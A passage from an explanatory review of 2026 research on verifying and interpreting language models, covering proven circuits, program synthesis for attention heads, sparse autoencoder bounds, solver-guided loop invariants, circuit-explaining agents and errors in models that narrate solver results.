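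The final circuit has three connections, which run from the token vectors to the first MLP, from that MLP to one programmed head, and from that head to the output. All four claims hold on the 1,280 prompts. Cutting any one connection changes the choice on 640 of the prompts, and the choice is robust to changes of at least 0.015 on every prompt. The check took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search, because the whole circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions once the prompt is fixed.

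The result applies to a model that Somani modified to prove things about it. It doesn't show that the original attention heads follow the program, or that the unmodified model has a three-connection circuit. The modifications did little harm to the model's general ability. Its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, rose from 24.7 to 25.6 when the programs replaced the heads. The solver found a short artificial input outside the domain on which the equivalence fails.

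### Why the right answers don't reveal the mechanism

With the programs in place, the full model chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts in the domain. It also chose correctly on 1,256 of them (98%) when Somani set the two original heads to zero, before installing any program, so the model has a backup route for those prompts that doesn't use the two heads.

Before any further training, the model with the programs made 23 mistakes, all on the 24 prompts that the backup route gets wrong, so the programs had corrected only one choice. Someone who measured only the model's accuracy, 98.2%, would have credited the programs with all 1,257 correct choices.

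Further training made it harder to tell what the programs were doing. When Somani retrained the whole model, it eventually got every prompt right. But removing the programs no longer changed any of its choices, because other parts of the model had learned to do the task without them. The same thing happened in the tiny model.

Somani solved this by freezing all the weights except those that carry the programmed heads' output to the rest of the model. Setting these heads to zero also removes the effect of training, so the model without them is exactly the same as before training and still gets 1,256 prompts right. Training therefore can't create a new way for the model to answer correctly without the programs, though the old one remains.

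This also limits what we can conclude from the edge-necessity proof. Cutting the connection from the programmed head changes 640 choices within the circuit, where everything else is zero, but removing both programmed heads from the full model changes only 24. An engineer who wanted to stop the model from closing quotes correctly would also have to find the backup route.

### Programs accepted because they are similar

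In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) accept approximate matches and cover far more heads. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends and had it write a Python program that predicts the attention weights from the text alone. They then gave the model the examples on which its program did best and worst, and let it revise the program once. Programs for all 1,664 heads of four models, including GPT-2 and a Llama model with three billion parameters, cost about $150.

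The score is the overlap between predicted and actual weights. If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives them 1, 0 and 0, the overlap is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 54%. For the Llama model, the best program for each head averaged 79% overlap. In GPT-2, the best program for a head had nearly always been written for a different head. Many of the programs direct most attention to the first token.

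Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16%, and the models kept their scores on question-answering tests with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. The question-answering result is weaker evidence for the programs than it appears, because deleting the same heads did about as well as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Hayes and colleagues, who report this comparison, conclude that the programs matter only once the replacements include heads that affect the test scores.

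### Bounds on a readable stand-in

Much current work explains language models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a wide extra network that learns to reproduce the vectors at one layer while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers label each unit by the texts that activate it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a network verifier to bound how far such an autoencoder can differ from the layer it reproduces.

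When one word in a sentence was replaced with a synonym, the 20 most active units of GPT-2's autoencoder before and after the change overlapped by only 37% on average. The proven error bounds grew in later layers, but so did the errors that an attack could find, so loose bounds don't explain the trend. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the proven bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 units provably stayed the same, perhaps because GPT-2 itself is unstable. A single synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

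Another of their training methods resembles CEGIS. An attack searches for vectors that the stand-in handles badly, and these become training data. But the guarantee covers only one layer at a time, within a region built from that layer's observed vectors, because verifiers can't yet carry a set of inputs through the full model. It also covers only the numbers, and nobody has proved that a unit labelled "pathogen" responds to pathogens.

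### A closed loop, but with no trained network in it

The nearest thing to a complete loop for transformers is in Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*. They work with C-RASP, a small language that can express many of the tasks transformers learn. This C-RASP program, in plain words, recognises balanced brackets:

```
opens      = number of "[" so far
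closes     = number of "]" so far
violation  = closes is greater than opens
accept     = no violation so far, and opens = closes
```

The learner makes small random changes to a candidate program and tends to keep those that reduce its errors on a set of examples. The checker translates the candidate and a reference program into a form that an existing model checker can compare on strings of every length. Any string on which the two programs differ is added to the examples.

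For balanced brackets, the learner alone scored 99.5% on new strings after four seconds. With the checker, it took 21 rounds and 69 seconds to produce a provably equivalent program. The loop succeeded on 15 of 18 languages within the time limit. It is not guaranteed to finish, because no algorithm can decide every question about C-RASP programs.

The reference in these experiments is another C-RASP program, so the loop simplifies programs rather than explaining networks. If the reference were a trained transformer, the checker would have to reason about the transformer itself. Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable, and exact translations into C-RASP exist only for idealized transformers. The method in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* starts from a trained transformer and rewrites it as a program, but it then uses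 experiments, not a solver, to find a small part of the program that is sufficient on its own. As of late 2026, no published system appears to revise a program automatically until a solver proves that it matches a trained transformer.

### Language models as learners

A language model can replace the learner in the synthesis loop. The best evidence on how well this works comes from loop invariants, which are statements about a program's variables that stay true each time a loop in the program repeats. To prove a program correct, an invariant must be true at the start, stay true after every repetition and imply the desired result at the end. A solver can check all three conditions.

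Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, had three OpenAI reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 write invariants for 133 short C programs. When the Z3 solver rejected an invariant, the model received the counterexample and tried again. All three models solved all 133 programs, compared with 107 for an earlier system based on GPT-4:

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
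|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 128 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 95 | 28 | 8 | 2 |

The strongest model needed the solver only to confirm its answers. The benchmark dates from 2018, so the models' training data may also have included similar solutions.

Harder loops leave more room for feedback. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, study loops whose behaviour changes partway through, such as this one:

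```
start:   x = 0,  w = 0,  y > z
repeat:  if x < z:   w = w + 1,  x = x + 1
         otherwise:  w = w − 2,  x = x + 1
show:    if x > y + z at the end, then w ≤ 0
```

The tool CLOVER has the model write a separate statement for each branch. In one run, the statement for x < z correctly included w = x, but the one for x ≥ z included w = −2(x − z). The solver returned the state x = 3, z = 3, w = 3. The next step leads to x = 4 and w = 1, which none of the statements allowed. CLOVER traced the failure to the second branch and had the model repair only that statement. After four repairs, that statement contained w = 3z − 2x, which gives 1 when x is 4 and z is 3.

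CLOVER solved 35 of 54 such loops, compared with 29 for the best competing tool. Without the step that locates the faulty branch, it solved 27. By contrast, *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) reports that adding the checker's raw counterexamples to the prompt didn't help and often made results worse, especially with smaller models. The prompts already listed the invariants that the checker had disproved, so the counterexamples mostly added length. These results suggest that telling a model which part of its answer is wrong helps more than giving it a long trace of the failure.

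A language model can also propose a candidate that doesn't fit all earlier examples, which breaks an assumption behind the proofs that the loop must end. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on writing access-control rules, points out that the model may repeat an old mistake. Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes proposed regular expressions that contradicted examples in the prompt, so they first test each proposal on all stored examples and ask for a repair if it fails. Such a filter restores the assumption if it blocks every inconsistent proposal, but theirs lets the best one through when the attempts run out. Even a strict filter can't guarantee that the model will ever find the right answer. The final check is as reliable as before, because it doesn't depend on where the candidate came from.

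### Agents that test their own explanations

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to circuits, with experiments instead of proofs. Its agent, HyVE, looks at one part of a circuit, proposes what it does and writes code to test the hypothesis. For example, to test whether an MLP detects the letter x, it can swap the MLP's output between positions with and without an x and check whether the model's answers change as the hypothesis predicts. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

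The test set contained 84 small transformers built to follow known programs, so the right explanations were available. With the best model for each measure, HyVE chose the right category for 79% of the parts and described the overall task correctly for 83% of the circuits. Without the testing step, task accuracy fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models usually had sensible ideas but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, yet only 52% of its code ran without errors.

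The agent decides whether its experiment supports the hypothesis, so it can accept a wrong hypothesis after a poorly chosen test. In a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, Claude explained eight of ten parts correctly and Gemini only one. Gemini often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the small circuits to Claude Code, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but it tested its explanation by changing something inside the model in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

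### From the solver's reply to the user's answer

A proof covers the solver's reply, but a language model that reports the reply can still misstate it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, gave five open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, a verified reply to a yes-or-no question and asked them to state the conclusion. Under neutral conditions, four models made no mistakes, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text next to the reply caused far more reversals. Some answers quoted the solver correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a check on the quoted reply would have missed these errors.

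Warning the models about misleading text reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Huang and Deng recommend having ordinary code compute the conclusion from the solver's reply and show it to the user directly. The only step then not covered by a certificate is translating the user's question into a formula, and they suggest that human reviewers spend their time on that step.
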